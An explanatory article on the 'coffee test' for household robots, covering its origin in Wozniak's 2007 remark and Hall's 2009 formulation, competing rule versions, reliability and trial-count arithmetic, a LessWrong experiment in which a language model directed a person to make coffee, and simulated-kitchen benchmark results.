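# The coffee test for household robots and forecasts of when it will be passed

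## What is the coffee test and where did it come from?

The coffee test requires a household robot to enter a home it has never seen, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee with whatever is there. The robot must not have trained or rehearsed in that kitchen, or been given a map of the home.

People also call the coffee test the Wozniak test, after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The name is a little misleading, because Wozniak only predicted that no robot would ever make coffee, and someone else turned his prediction into a test about two years later. Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do the broad range of tasks people can do, adopted the task in 2009 as a benchmark for their field. Forecasting sites and an expert survey have since collected predictions of when a robot will manage it.

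### What Wozniak said

The remark comes from an interview that Wozniak gave to IDG Now, a Brazilian technology magazine, in 2007. The exact day is uncertain, but he must have spoken by 23 July, when Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) described the interview as recent and quoted an English version at length. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) cites the interview as "Wozniak and Moon 2007". Moon was presumably the interviewer.

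The interviewer had asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming. Wozniak replied that it was, but very slowly. He thought the human walk was still almost impossible to copy, and he expected each robot to do one thing well. He then made the remark that people remember: "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never."

The steps he went on to list show that he meant more than making coffee, which a vending machine can do. The machine would have to walk to a house guided by some kind of vision system, get through the door properly, go the wrong way, turn back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. He said a person spends 10 or 20 years learning to do all this, and a computer would have to go through the same learning, partly by watching other people make coffee. "You can't program these things, you have to learn it," he said. He finished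 by saying that we would never have artificial intelligence and that a pet is smarter than any computer.

Wozniak did not use the word "unfamiliar" in the passages the blogger quoted, but somebody who takes a wrong turn on the way to the kitchen is presumably in a strange house. The blogger read him that way too, and replied that a visitor to a new friend's home can find the kitchen in seconds. Wozniak also set no rules about who would judge the test, how long the robot would have or what help it could get. The English wording may be partly the result of translation, so the gist deserves more weight than the exact words.

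The blogger's main complaint was that Wozniak had gone from "this task is very complicated" to "this task can only be learned", which does not follow. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, did not have to learn chess as Kasparov had. Its programmers did the learning and wrote the results into the machine. Once people understood walking or coffee-making well enough, they could do the same for a robot. This seems right as an answer to Wozniak's "never", but it is a weaker objection to his point about learning, because kitchens vary from house to house, unlike chessboards.

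Wozniak did not hold to "never" for long. In September 2007, *Apple Co-Founder Looks to Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (Vizard, 2007) reported that he told an audience in Tampa he hoped for robots that ordinary users could easily program to do specific tasks. This hope was odd given his claim about two months earlier that nobody could program a machine to make coffee, although he did not mention coffee in Tampa. In February 2013, The Next Web (2013) reported on a talk at the Georgia Institute of Technology where he said of computers that become like brains, "I used to think that will never happen," but now expected them in the distant future.

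On 25 March 2015, eight years after presenting coffee-making as impossible for a robot, Wozniak raised it again at a pair of trade shows in Chicago. In *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*, Weber (2015) described asking him whether humanoid robots would ever be as common as laptops and smartphones. Wozniak expected to see them in homes and factories in the near future. He also challenged entrepreneurs to create a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and suggested this as a goal for a 15-year-old inventor.

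This is the closest Wozniak came to setting a test. It differs from the usual version because he named a particular house, and a builder could in principle prepare a robot for that house. The coffee test predates the 2010 video interview with him that some accounts give as its origin. The remark had been circulating since 2007, and the test was in writing by the end of 2009.

### How the remark became a test

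J. Storrs Hall wrote the test down. He also wrote the book *Beyond AI* and blogged for the Foresight Institute, an organisation best known for its interest in nanotechnology. In October 2009 he took part in a workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel had organised it to start a roadmap towards AGI. The roadmap needed milestones, so the participants tried to name tasks that a general intelligence could do and that no hand-coded program could.

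The classic candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Hall agreed that it had many strengths but reported two complaints: that it sets the bar too high, and that it measures the wrong thing, since the machine has to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence. He made his own suggestion under the heading "The Wozniak Test" in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, which he wrote the week after the workshop. He recalled Wozniak's opinion that a robot able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house would "never" exist, then introduced his scenario as "the one I proposed", which is strong evidence that he devised the test.

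That post is undated, but its date can be inferred from the workshop. Hall was already using the name in *Robo Habilis*, a follow-up in the Foresight Institute's archive for October 2009. There he restated the task as making coffee "in any randomly-chosen home" and treated it as a special case of the older "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. Nilsson had proposed measuring machines by the share of human jobs they could do acceptably.

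Hall expanded Wozniak's remark. He added the word "unfamiliar", made the householder a stranger to the team running the experiment, and wrote a scenario that runs from the front door to the serving of the cup. Wozniak had used the coffee example to argue that something could not happen, but Hall wanted a test that robots would one day pass. He called it "a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI". The Latin means "bridge of asses" and is an old nickname for a theorem early in Euclid's geometry that separated pupils who could go on from those who could not. "Embodied" means that the intelligence has a body to act with.

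Hall sided with Wozniak against the blogger on learning. He accepted that a programmer could give the robot a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured, but thought that writing out the hand movements for each would be too much work, because worktops and coffee containers differ. The robot would almost certainly have to learn from examples and practice, and apply what it learned to new situations. He guessed that a 10-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in a variety of homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of others. That week is closer to Wozniak's 10 or 20 years than it seems, because the child has already spent ten years walking, looking and handling cups.

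In a later Foresight Institute post, *AI: how close are we?*, Hall doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the test. He named Mahru-Z, a Korean robot maid, and the PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage, as two of the better ones. But he thought robots were on course to be usable in another decade and skilful in the decade after that, or roughly 2030.

The test reached a wider research audience in 2012, when Adams and colleagues, a group of twelve that included Hall, Goertzel and Arel, published the results of the roadmap discussions in *AI Magazine*. It was one of seven milestone scenarios, alongside others such as learning to play unfamiliar video games and working through a school reading curriculum. The article reproduced most of Hall's text nearly word for word, but Wozniak's "never" in Hall's post became "expressed doubt". It also described the test as "a Turing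 test equivalent for embodied AGI" instead of a bridge of asses (*pons asinorum*). If one takes the metaphors seriously, this makes passing the test a greater achievement, because a pupil who gets past the *pons asinorum* has only shown that he can start on the harder theorems, whereas people tend to treat the Turing test as the final goal.

Later summaries often leave out Hall. Manifold, a site where users bet on forecasts, has a question on whether a robot able to pass the test will exist before 2029. Its background text says Wozniak proposed the test "as a benchmark" for autonomous robots, and lists the unfamiliar house, the search for the kitchen and the choice of tools and ingredients as though he had set those requirements. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), a commentary for investors, correctly describes his 2007 remark as a prediction that robots would never make a cup of coffee.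 The mistake is small, but anyone who goes to Wozniak for the conditions a robot must meet to pass will find only a prediction and a challenge about his own house.

### The basic terms, in one kitchen

An imaginary robot can illustrate most of the vocabulary that roboticists use about kitchens. Its builders have taught it to make coffee in their laboratory with one pod machine, which takes sealed capsules. It lifts the lid, drops the capsule in, closes the lid, puts a mug under the spout and presses a button. Then they take it to a stranger's flat, where the only equipment is a stovetop pot that has no button and doesn't take capsules. To use the pot, the robot has to unscrew it, fill the base with water, spoon ground coffee into a metal basket, screw the top back on and leave the pot on a hot burner until the coffee rises.

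A robot that can work the pod machine and nothing else is an example of narrow AI. Adams and colleagues give the example of Deep Blue, which could not readily apply its chess skill to other problems unless people substantially reprogrammed it. An AGI with a suitable body would work out how to use the pot by looking at it, and would also work out many tasks unrelated to coffee. Definitions of AGI differ on whether physical tasks count, so a machine could meet some of them without being able to make coffee.

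The robot probably learned to use the pod machine through *learning from demonstration*, which means training on recordings of people doing the task. Often a person steers the robot with a pair of hand controllers, and its arms copy the movements while its cameras record the scene. After many sessions, the builders have a large set of examples that pair what the cameras showed with what the arms did next. They then train a neural network to produce the arm movements from the camera images. Wozniak's remark about watching how other people make coffee describes this fairly well.

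Controlling a robot remotely in this way is called *teleoperation*. An operator can use it to collect training data or to perform the task in a demonstration. Video of a teleoperated robot can look just like video of one acting on its own.

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "make me a coffee", and repeatedly outputs robot movements as the scene changes. Developers commonly start with a network already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, then train it on demonstrations of many different tasks. This gives the robot in the stranger's flat some chance, because it may recognise a stovetop pot from photographs even if no robot in its training data ever held one. But it can't work out how hard to twist the top just from recognising the pot.

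The builders could help the robot with *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a general model on data from one task or place. They might steer the robot through filling the pot fifty times in that kitchen and train the model on the recordings. The robot might then make excellent coffee there, but the result would not count because the coffee test requires an *unfamiliar kitchen*, meaning one in which the robot has had no training, mapping or rehearsal. This condition also covers the appliances and objects, so bringing the laboratory's pod machine to the flat would break it.

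A robot does a task *zero-shot* when it has no training data from the particular home or objects in the trial. It may have been trained elsewhere. A robot that had practised with stovetop pots in a hundred other homes would still be working zero-shot in this one if the pot and everything else it handled were also new to it. The same would be true of Hall's 10-year-old after a week in other people's kitchens.

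*Transfer* means keeping a skill when the room, appliance or object changes, and it comes in degrees. If the builders move their pod machine to another room, the robot has to find it and reach for it from a new angle, but the movements stay much the same. A pod machine of another make has its lid and button in different places. The stovetop pot requires nearly all new movements, though the robot can still pick up a mug as before. A company that announces a robot able to make coffee "in new kitchens" could mean any of these changes, and in a stranger's home the robot may face all of them at once.

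## What exactly must a robot do to pass?

Nobody owns the coffee test, so it has no official rules, and a robot could pass one version and fail another.

In the shortest version, found in encyclopedias, a machine must enter an average American home and work out how to make coffee. It has to find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and push the right buttons. Hall's scenario for the Foresight Institute covers a whole visit. Manifold has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecasting question resolves as yes or no.

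Another version, from a survey of experts, requires the robot to make coffee in "three different unstructured, unfamiliar environments of equivalent complexity to an ordinary home" and "without making any mistakes". Gunz quoted this wording in a footnote without naming the survey. It may be the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly poll of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. This is a guess based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which mentions that recent rounds of the panel covered robotics.

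### The four versions compared

| Condition | Encyclopedia version | Hall, for the Foresight Institute | Manifold | Expert survey, from Gunz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | An average American home | A typical house or flat whose occupant has no link to the team | An unfamiliar residence | Unfamiliar places as complex as a home |
| Number of places | One, by implication | One, by implication | One, by implication | Three |
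| Start | Robot enters | Robot knocks or rings, explains itself and waits for an invitation | Robot enters | Not stated |
| Supplies | Robot finds them | Robot finds them and may ask | Robot identifies them | Not stated |
| Coffee maker | A machine with buttons | Whatever the household has | Whatever is available | Not stated |
| Finish | Brewed coffee | Coffee to the householder's taste, served in another room | A "properly prepared" cup | A cup of coffee |
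| Type of machine | Any | Any robot | Any robot | Any robot |
| Time limit | None | None | 20 minutes | None |
| Mistakes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None allowed |
| Earlier scan of the home | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Help from people | Not stated | Answers to questions, but no physical help | Robot must navigate "autonomously"; remote help not mentioned | Not stated |
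| Witness | Not stated | The householder is there, but there is no appointed judge | None, but there must be a public report and journal or media coverage | Not stated |

Hall's robot has the most to do, because it has to behave like a visitor. It starts at the door, so it doesn't have to walk to the house as Wozniak described, but it must explain itself to a householder who has agreed to the test and has no special knowledge of AI or robotics. Then it has to learn how she likes her coffee, use the fridge if she takes milk, and carry a full cup through the house to her in another room. A robot that left a cup of black coffee under the spout would fail Hall's test, though it would probably satisfy Manifold's criteria.

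The encyclopedia version assumes a coffee machine with buttons, so it does not cover making coffee in a stovetop pot. It also omits the word "unfamiliar". The requirement that the robot work out how to make coffee suggests that it has not done so in that home before, but a literal reading could allow the builders to rehearse in an average American home for months.

The expert survey's version is stricter than the others in that only it requires the robot to work in more than one place and to make no mistakes. It is looser in two other ways. The "environment" must be as complex as a home but need not be one, so a mock flat in a warehouse might do. The robot also does not have to use the equipment it finds. Hall pointed out that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper than programming most of the skills by hand. Such a robot could pass the survey's version by serving coffee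 in three unfamiliar flats without opening a cupboard. It would fail the other three versions, because in each the robot has to find or handle what is in the kitchen.

The meaning of "mistakes" is also unclear. A dropped cup is surely a mistake, but opening the wrong cupboard may not be one. Wozniak's imagined machine went the wrong way and turned back before it found the kitchen, so a robot that did exactly what he described would fail on a strict reading.

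Manifold's criteria are the longest, but parts of them are unclear. One condition requires the robot to have "successfully completed The Coffee Test", which the criteria are supposed to define. Another requires it to adapt to different lighting conditions and surfaces. That would be hard to show in a single visit to one kitchen, but the criteria don't require a second home. The examples of what the robot should handle include filters, grinders and kettles, but making instant coffee doesn't require a grinder. The words "such as" before these lists suggest that the robot needs to handle only what the kitchen contains.

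These ambiguities also affect a second Manifold question, about the year in which such a robot will exist. It uses the same criteria without the deadline, and still includes the statement that the question will resolve to "YES", although the possible answers are ranges of years.

### Help, witnesses and the type of machine

None of the versions requires a humanoid robot, or even legs. This seems right, since how the robot moves doesn't matter to a householder who wants coffee. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise assesses whichever robot performs best at each task, whether it is a humanoid, an arm, a wheeled platform or a drone. The test's home setting does limit which robots could pass. An arm bolted to a worktop can't enter the home, and a wheeled robot will struggle if the kitchen is upstairs.

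Remote help is a more serious gap. Hall wrote that nobody may physically assist the robot, which does not clearly exclude an operator using hand controllers in another city. But teleoperation would defeat his purpose. He wanted a strenuous test of a system's adaptiveness and common sense, and a teleoperated robot would rely on the operator's. Manifold's criteria use the word "autonomously" only for moving through the home. For handling tools and following the steps, they require a demonstrated ability or capability. Whoever settles the question would probably reject a teleoperated pass, but the wording does not require it.

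Spoken help is harder to judge. Hall lets the robot ask the householder questions, and says some of the task requires it, since the robot can't guess how she takes her coffee. In his example, she points to a cabinet and says the coffee is in there. A human guest would ask too, so this seems fair. But Hall sets no limit on questions, so a householder could talk the robot through every button on the machine. A reasonable rule would let her say what she wants and where things are, and leave the robot to work out how to make the coffee.

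Some forecasts describe coffee-making robots that would fail on these points. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes a slow-progress scenario that the institute gave its panel. In the scenario, household robots can make a cup of coffee in some modern homes by the end of 2030, but they need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. Such a robot might be worth buying, but it would fail the coffee test because a stranger's kitchen is not a consistent environment and "guidance" could easily include an operator taking over.

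Only Manifold requires proof: a public report on the robot's design and performance, including the time taken, and coverage in a peer-reviewed journal or a relevant media outlet. A company could write the report itself, and a news site could repeat it, without any outsider having watched the test. The company would not have to disclose failed attempts.

A joke question on Manifold shows how much depends on this documentation. It copies the criteria but replaces "robot" with "human" and sets a deadline of 2040. According to its description, no human has been demonstrated to pass, and the 20-minute limit is "allegedly" comparable to an average person's time. People make coffee in other people's houses every day, but hardly anyone publishes a report about it, and traders gave the question only a 76% chance of a yes. A robot could likewise have the ability for some time before anyone documents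 it in the required way.

### A checklist for judging a demonstration

The published versions and the gaps in them suggest seven things to look for when a company or laboratory shows a robot making coffee.

1. The home, and everything the robot handled there, was absent from its training. Hall, Manifold and the expert survey all want the surroundings to be unfamiliar, although none of them mentions training data.
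2. Nobody gave the robot a map or scan of the home. This is an addition, since none of the published versions mentions it.
3. The robot found the supplies, by looking or by asking the householder. The encyclopedia version, Hall and Manifold all require it to find or identify them.
4. The coffee maker was new to the robot. Hall implies this by using whatever the household owns, and Manifold by asking the robot to adjust to variations in equipment.
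5. There was no intervention, by hand or by remote control. The ban on physical help is Hall's, and the explicit ban on remote control is an addition.
6. The robot completed the whole task in one continuous trial. The encyclopedia version, Hall and Manifold all begin with the robot entering the home and end with a cup of coffee. The word "continuous" is an addition, meant to exclude a film assembled from several attempts.
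7. Someone independent of the builders watched and reported every trial, including the failures. This is an addition too. Manifold asks for a public report but does not say who should write it.

The map needs its own item because a robot can have a map of a home that was not in its training data. Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, which develops home robots, told WFTV in *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that his team had used 3D room scans from more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data. He said the breakthrough came when the model began to use the map as a lasting guide in homes it had not seen before. Such a map helps a robot keep track of where the dishwasher is after it leaves the room. But someone or something has to map each new home, and WFTV did not report who or what did. If an engineer scans the home the day before the test, the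 robot already has the kitchen's location when it arrives.

A robot should be allowed to make its own map of the kitchen in the coffee test, since a human visitor also looks around, provided that the exploring happens during the trial and counts towards its time. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech that controls a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The team first sends the robot to explore a kitchen it has never seen, without telling it where things are. Its cameras and a laser scanner measure the room, and software turns the measurements into a digital copy that serves as its memory. So far the team has shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, neither of them making coffee.

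The reason for the fourth item is also Canberk's distinction between a model that learns structure it can carry to a new home and one that is "simply exploiting familiarity". A robot can learn one coffee machine so well that it looks skilful in any kitchen with that machine. An observer can't tell this from watching, so the builders would have to disclose which machines and homes they used in training. It would also help if somebody else chose the home, as Hall's later phrase "any randomly-chosen home" suggests, because a builder choosing among friends' houses will be tempted to pick a tidy one with a familiar pod machine.

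The demand for independent reports has a precedent in a related Manifold question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* It requires independent reviews, testimonials or high-quality case studies from real homes, and the robot must fail no more than 5% of the time on average. A commenter there was unimpressed by a company's video of a new robot, because the company could have set up the tasks, tuned the training to them and filmed several takes. Viewers couldn't tell from the video whether the company had done any of these things.

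The checklist leaves out speed and cost, both of which Epoch AI considers along with reliability and transfer. A robot that took two hours to make the coffee would pass by Hall's standard but not by Manifold's. The household-robot question allows five times the average human time, which is sensible for a machine that works while its owner does something else. For the coffee test, it is probably enough to report the time and let readers decide whether it is too slow.

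### Twelve steps in a row

A robot can be good at every part of the task and still fail often, because one bad step can make the whole attempt fail. Suppose the task has twelve steps: get through the door, find the kitchen, find the coffee maker, find the coffee, find a cup, fill the machine with water, fit a filter, spoon in the coffee, switch the machine on, notice when it has finished, pour, and carry the cup to the householder. Twelve is only an illustration, since the published versions don't specify a number of steps and a roboticist could divide most of these into several more.

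If the robot succeeds at each of the twelve steps 95% of the time, its *whole-task success rate*, the share of trials in which it completes every step, is 0.95¹², or 54%. A builder who reported only the average success per step could truthfully claim 95% for the same robot. The expert survey's version requires the robot to succeed in three homes in a row, and the chance of that is 0.54³, or 16%.

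| Success at each step | One home | Three homes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 2% |
| 95% | 54% | 16% |
| 98% | 78% | 48% |
| 99% | 89% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

To have an even chance of passing in three homes, the robot needs to succeed about 98% of the time at each step. Going from 95% to 98% means cutting failures from one step in 20 to one in 50.

All these figures assume independence, which means that failing at one step doesn't change the chance of failing at another. In real kitchens, failures will tend to occur together, because a dark, cluttered kitchen makes almost every step harder. A robot that does everything perfectly in 95 homes out of 100 and nothing right in the other five still averages 95% per step, but it completes the whole task in 95% of homes and has an 86% chance of succeeding in three random homes in a row.

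Uneven difficulty, by contrast, lowers the whole-task success rate. A robot that is perfect at eleven steps but manages the last only 40% of the time still averages 95% per step, yet it completes the task just 40% of the time. The 54% figure, which assumes that steps succeed independently, is therefore a rough guide, and measuring a robot's actual rate requires counting how many full attempts succeed.

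Recovery from errors can matter even more. Suppose the robot notices every failure, no failure does lasting damage, and it can retry each step once with the same 95% chance of success. The chance that both tries at a step fail is 1 in 400. The robot's chance of succeeding in one home rises from 54% to 97%, and its chance of succeeding in all three homes rises from 16% to 91%.

That assumption is generous, because a robot can recover from dropping a spoon but not from smashing a mug. If it can retry after only half of its failures, the figures are 73% for one home and 38% for three, still well above those for a robot that cannot retry at all.

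Whether a robot can recover from an error and still pass depends on the version. Under the household-robot question, a failure is an error that a person would have to fix, so a robot that drops a spoon and picks it up hasn't failed. The survey's wording is "without making any mistakes." If that rules out dropping the spoon, retries don't help and the chance of passing at three homes goes back to 16%. The most sensible reading is probably that a mistake is something the robot leaves wrong, but anyone forecasting the survey's version has to guess how the other respondents read it.

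Retries also take time. Manifold's limit is 20 minutes, so if the coffee takes five minutes to brew, the robot has about 80 seconds for each of the other eleven steps, which could be too little if it has to retry. When HomeBody's hand closes on nothing, it tries a different grip or moves to a new position, and if that doesn't work it makes a new plan. The researchers' video of it opening a drawer, failed attempts included, runs at up to 14 times normal speed in places.

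### How many trials are enough?

A single success shows that the robot can do the task, but gives very little evidence of how often it will succeed. A robot that fails 19 times out of 20 could still succeed in the only trial an observer sees.

A common way to express this is a 95% lower bound on the success rate, which is the rate at which a result as good as the one observed would happen only one time in 20. After one success in one trial, the bound is 5%, because a robot with a 5% success rate passes a single trial one time in 20. After three successes in three trials, the bound is 37%, the number whose cube is 0.05. After 30 successes in 30 trials, it is 90%.

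So even if a robot passed the expert survey's version in its only three trials, those trials wouldn't rule out that it fails more often than it succeeds. The bound is only the lowest success rate consistent with the coffee trials, not an estimate of how good the robot is. A robot with one success may be excellent, and someone who has seen it cook and clean in many other homes has good reason to think so.

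A single failure in 30 trials lowers the bound to 85%. The household-robot question allows a failure rate of at most 5%, and a robot would need 59 successes in a row to support that with the same confidence. This would be difficult for a research team, since each trial needs a different home and a willing householder, but less so for a company that plans to sell thousands of robots.

The number of homes matters as much as the number of trials. Thirty successes in one kitchen support a claim of a 90% success rate in that kitchen, which is no longer unfamiliar after the first trial. To support the same claim about unfamiliar homes, the robot needs to succeed in thirty different ones, and they should be a fair sample of the homes the claim covers. Tests in thirty flats in the same new building would provide little evidence about old houses.

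For the calculation to be valid, the builders must also decide on the number of trials beforehand and report them all. If they can choose which trials to publish, the bound is meaningless. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a company needs only one success to make a video.

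## Which parts of the task are hard for a robot?

A robot can fail the coffee test because it can't work out the next step or because it can't physically carry it out. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who set a series of household challenges for humanoid robots, thinks carrying out the steps is much harder. He says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that language models could list the steps for making tea two or three years ago, but that "ordering the steps is the easy part" and the hard part is picking up the teapot and filling it.

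To pass the coffee test, a robot that has the right list of steps must also work out where it is and recognise a kettle in front of it. An informal experiment with a language model and a human shows how much can go wrong at this stage.

### A person as the robot's body

Phil, a user of the forum LessWrong, read a Reddit comment that robots still can't go into a new house and make a coffee. He wondered whether a language model could do it if a person did the moving. From inside the front door of his London flat, he sent a photograph of the hallway to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to direct him to a cup of coffee. He would follow basic directions, take more photographs on request, and ask for clarification if an instruction was too advanced.

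Claude sent Phil to the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom before it found the kitchen. There it mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle, a Thermos mug for a French press and a jar of cocoa for instant coffee. It corrected the cocoa mistake because it had asked for a photograph of the ingredients before going on. It never found the real kettle, which was on a worktop outside all the photographs, and it never asked for a view of the whole room. Eventually it told Phil to boil water in the saucepan.

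When Phil turned the knob on the stove, he heard gas but saw no flame. Claude correctly told him to turn it off immediately, but then wrongly decided that the stove needed a lighter, when it had an ignition button. Phil found a lighter in a drawer and carried on. Without Claude's help, he then added what he usually takes in coffee and ended up with "a perfectly okay mug of coffee."

A commenter under the post counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without human help:

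1. It failed to navigate between the rooms.
2. It confused the back right burner with the front right one, so the flame was next to the pan instead of under it.
3. It identified some other containers, possibly of salt, as milk bottles. The commenter allowed that a closer photograph might have corrected this.

The commenter guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, including finding the milk and sugar. Three failures in seven minutes is one failure per 2.3 human minutes. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is e^(−*t*/2.3). This is 50% for 1.6 minutes and about 5% for the full seven.

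That 1.6 minutes is a rough *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, put Sonnet 4.5's horizon for real-world coffee-making at about two minutes, probably based on the same experiment. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes on tasks that mostly involved software.

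The coffee figure is very uncertain. The commenter gave a 95% confidence interval, calculated by Claude, of 33 seconds to 8 minutes. Across that range, the chance of a clean seven-minute run goes from about 1 in 7,000 to 55%. It is also doubtful that the rate is constant, because the first mistake would not have happened in a flat with its kitchen beside the front door. On the other hand, Phil admitted to helping Claude several times. He didn't try the experiment with a person giving the directions. Another commenter, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, thought a moderately skilled person would do better than Claude, but by less than one might think.

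Other people have since tried it in their own homes. One reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, made no real mistakes, though in a smaller and tidier flat than Phil's. Among the 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guided a user to a cup of coffee in six minutes. Its only plausible mistake was not telling him to open the kettle before turning on the tap. The kitchen was next to the entrance, so the model did not have to find it. Someone else tried Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and said both failed badly. These are single runs that nobody checked, but they suggest that the better models can now direct the task in an easy home if a human handles the objects.

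### Moravec's paradox

Holson's remark about the teapot is an example of Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. People find the older skills effortless, so they underestimate how difficult those skills are.

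A more mundane explanation is a shortage of data. People have written many instructions for making coffee, but almost nobody has recorded how firmly to grip the jar. Holson says that each step towards a more general skill seems to take about ten times as much data. This explanation is more encouraging for robot builders than the evolutionary one, because they can pay people to record more demonstrations.

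Moravec included seeing among the hard skills, which fits Sonnet's results well. Sonnet's recipe was fine, but it had most of its trouble working out what the photographs showed and where things were in the flat. Holson's contrast between ordering the steps and handling the teapot leaves out seeing.

### Coffee in simulated kitchens

Simulation lets researchers test a single step many times without breaking real mugs. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 floor plans from real American homes with 50 sets of fittings to make 2,500 virtual kitchens for training. It keeps ten other kitchens for testing, with fittings and appliances that do not appear in the training set. In PrepareCoffee, one of its everyday tasks, a robot arm on a wheeled base has to take a mug from a cabinet, put it under the coffee machine and press the start button.

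The most relevant result for the coffee test comes from GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model that the team trained only in the 2,500 training kitchens. In the ten unfamiliar kitchens, it succeeded in 42% of trials of single-step tasks. It averaged 0.0% there on 16 multi-step tasks that it had practised in the training kitchens, including PrepareCoffee. The team ran 30 trials of each task, and one success would have raised the average to 0.2%, so the robot never made the coffee.

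The team then fine-tuned the model on 500 demonstrations of each task in the test kitchens. The kitchens were no longer unfamiliar, but the results show which steps are hard even after this training.

| Simulated task | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Switch on an electric kettle | 93% |
| Open a cabinet | 87% |
| Turn on a tap | 63% |
| Drive to a named place in the kitchen | 60% |
| Put a mug under the coffee machine | 60% |
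| Put the lid on a blender | 37% |
| Turn off a stove burner | 37% |
| Tip vegetables from a pan onto a plate | 20% |
| PrepareCoffee | 13% |
| Gather glasses and bowls into one cabinet | 7% |

Nasiriany and colleagues found that the most common failure in PrepareCoffee was putting the mug in the wrong place under the machine. The tolerance is small. *CAPEX* (2026), which uses the same simulator, counts a placement as successful only if the mug is within 4 cm of the right spot horizontally and 10 cm vertically, and the gripper has moved away.

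Other systems also have trouble placing the mug. *WorldToken* (2026) trained a model twice on an earlier version of the benchmark. With the most training data, the model pressed the coffee machine's button in about 95% of trials and completed the mug-serving task in 65% to 69%, but put the mug under the machine in only 33% to 42%. Placing the mug under the machine is probably harder because the mug has to fit a narrow space beneath an overhang, whereas a mug being served can go almost anywhere on the worktop. The model in *SLA* (2026) closed drawers 97% of the time but put the mug in place only 25% of the time.

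Language models that know how to make coffee still often fail at the physical steps when they control an arm. In *CAPEX*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than the model that directed a person to coffee in six minutes, controlled a simulated arm and got the mug under the machine in 3 of 20 attempts. A method for learning from experience raised this to 6. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) gave a Gemini model control of an arm, and the model failed all ten attempts to place the mug and all ten to press the button. Pressing a button can therefore be hard for a language model controlling an arm, even though it is easy for a network trained on the movement.

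Nasiriany and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned model under changed conditions. On the practised multi-step tasks, rewording the instruction reduced its success rate from 41% to 38%. Slightly moving the cameras reduced it to 29%, and starting with the arm in a different position reduced it to 28%. This supports Holson, since moving the cameras lowered the success rate much more than rewording the instruction did.

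Scores have risen since, but the newer figures should be read with caution. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) reports that a system scored 57% overall on the benchmark's 50 test tasks, compared with 17% for an older model, but both scores were measured in the kitchens used for training. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 44% for placing the mug and 22% for PrepareCoffee, in a table that does not identify the kitchens. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), a robot placed the mug in 16 of 20 trials, all with the same kitchen layout and style. When the benchmark's maintainer re-ran the system described in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), it placed the mug in 5 of 30 trials.

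Tests described as "unseen" can include familiar kitchen styles. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a common procedure for the older benchmark in which the objects are new to the robot, but only two of the five test scenes have styles absent from training. The clearest figures for unfamiliar kitchens are still those of Nasiriany and colleagues, who also tested how much variety in training helps with single-step tasks. Increasing the number of training kitchens from 5 to 25 raised success in unfamiliar ones from 30% to 40%, but increasing it to 2,500 raised success only to 45%.

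### From the front door to the cup

To get in, the robot has to find the door handle, work out how it turns, and move the door along the arc its hinges allow. If it pulls straight back, it strains against the hinges and may lose its grip. It also has to keep the door from closing on it as it goes through. The simulated kitchens have no front doors, so they provide no success rate for this. Opening a cabinet is a similar task on a smaller scale, except that the robot doesn't have to go through the opening.

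Finding the kitchen takes less dexterity but requires a good memory. The robot has to combine a series of views into a plan of the home, remember which doors it has tried, and guess what is behind the others. Sonnet's directions often made sense individually but did not fit any single layout of the flat. It also kept returning to doors it had already seen instead of looking for new ones. Phil pointed out that he had walked past the kitchen door on the way to the wrong room, and would have noticed it himself without turning his head. A robot with its cameras always on would have the same advantage over a model that sees only occasional photographs. The benchmark's navigation task does not test finding the kitchen, because the robot is already there.

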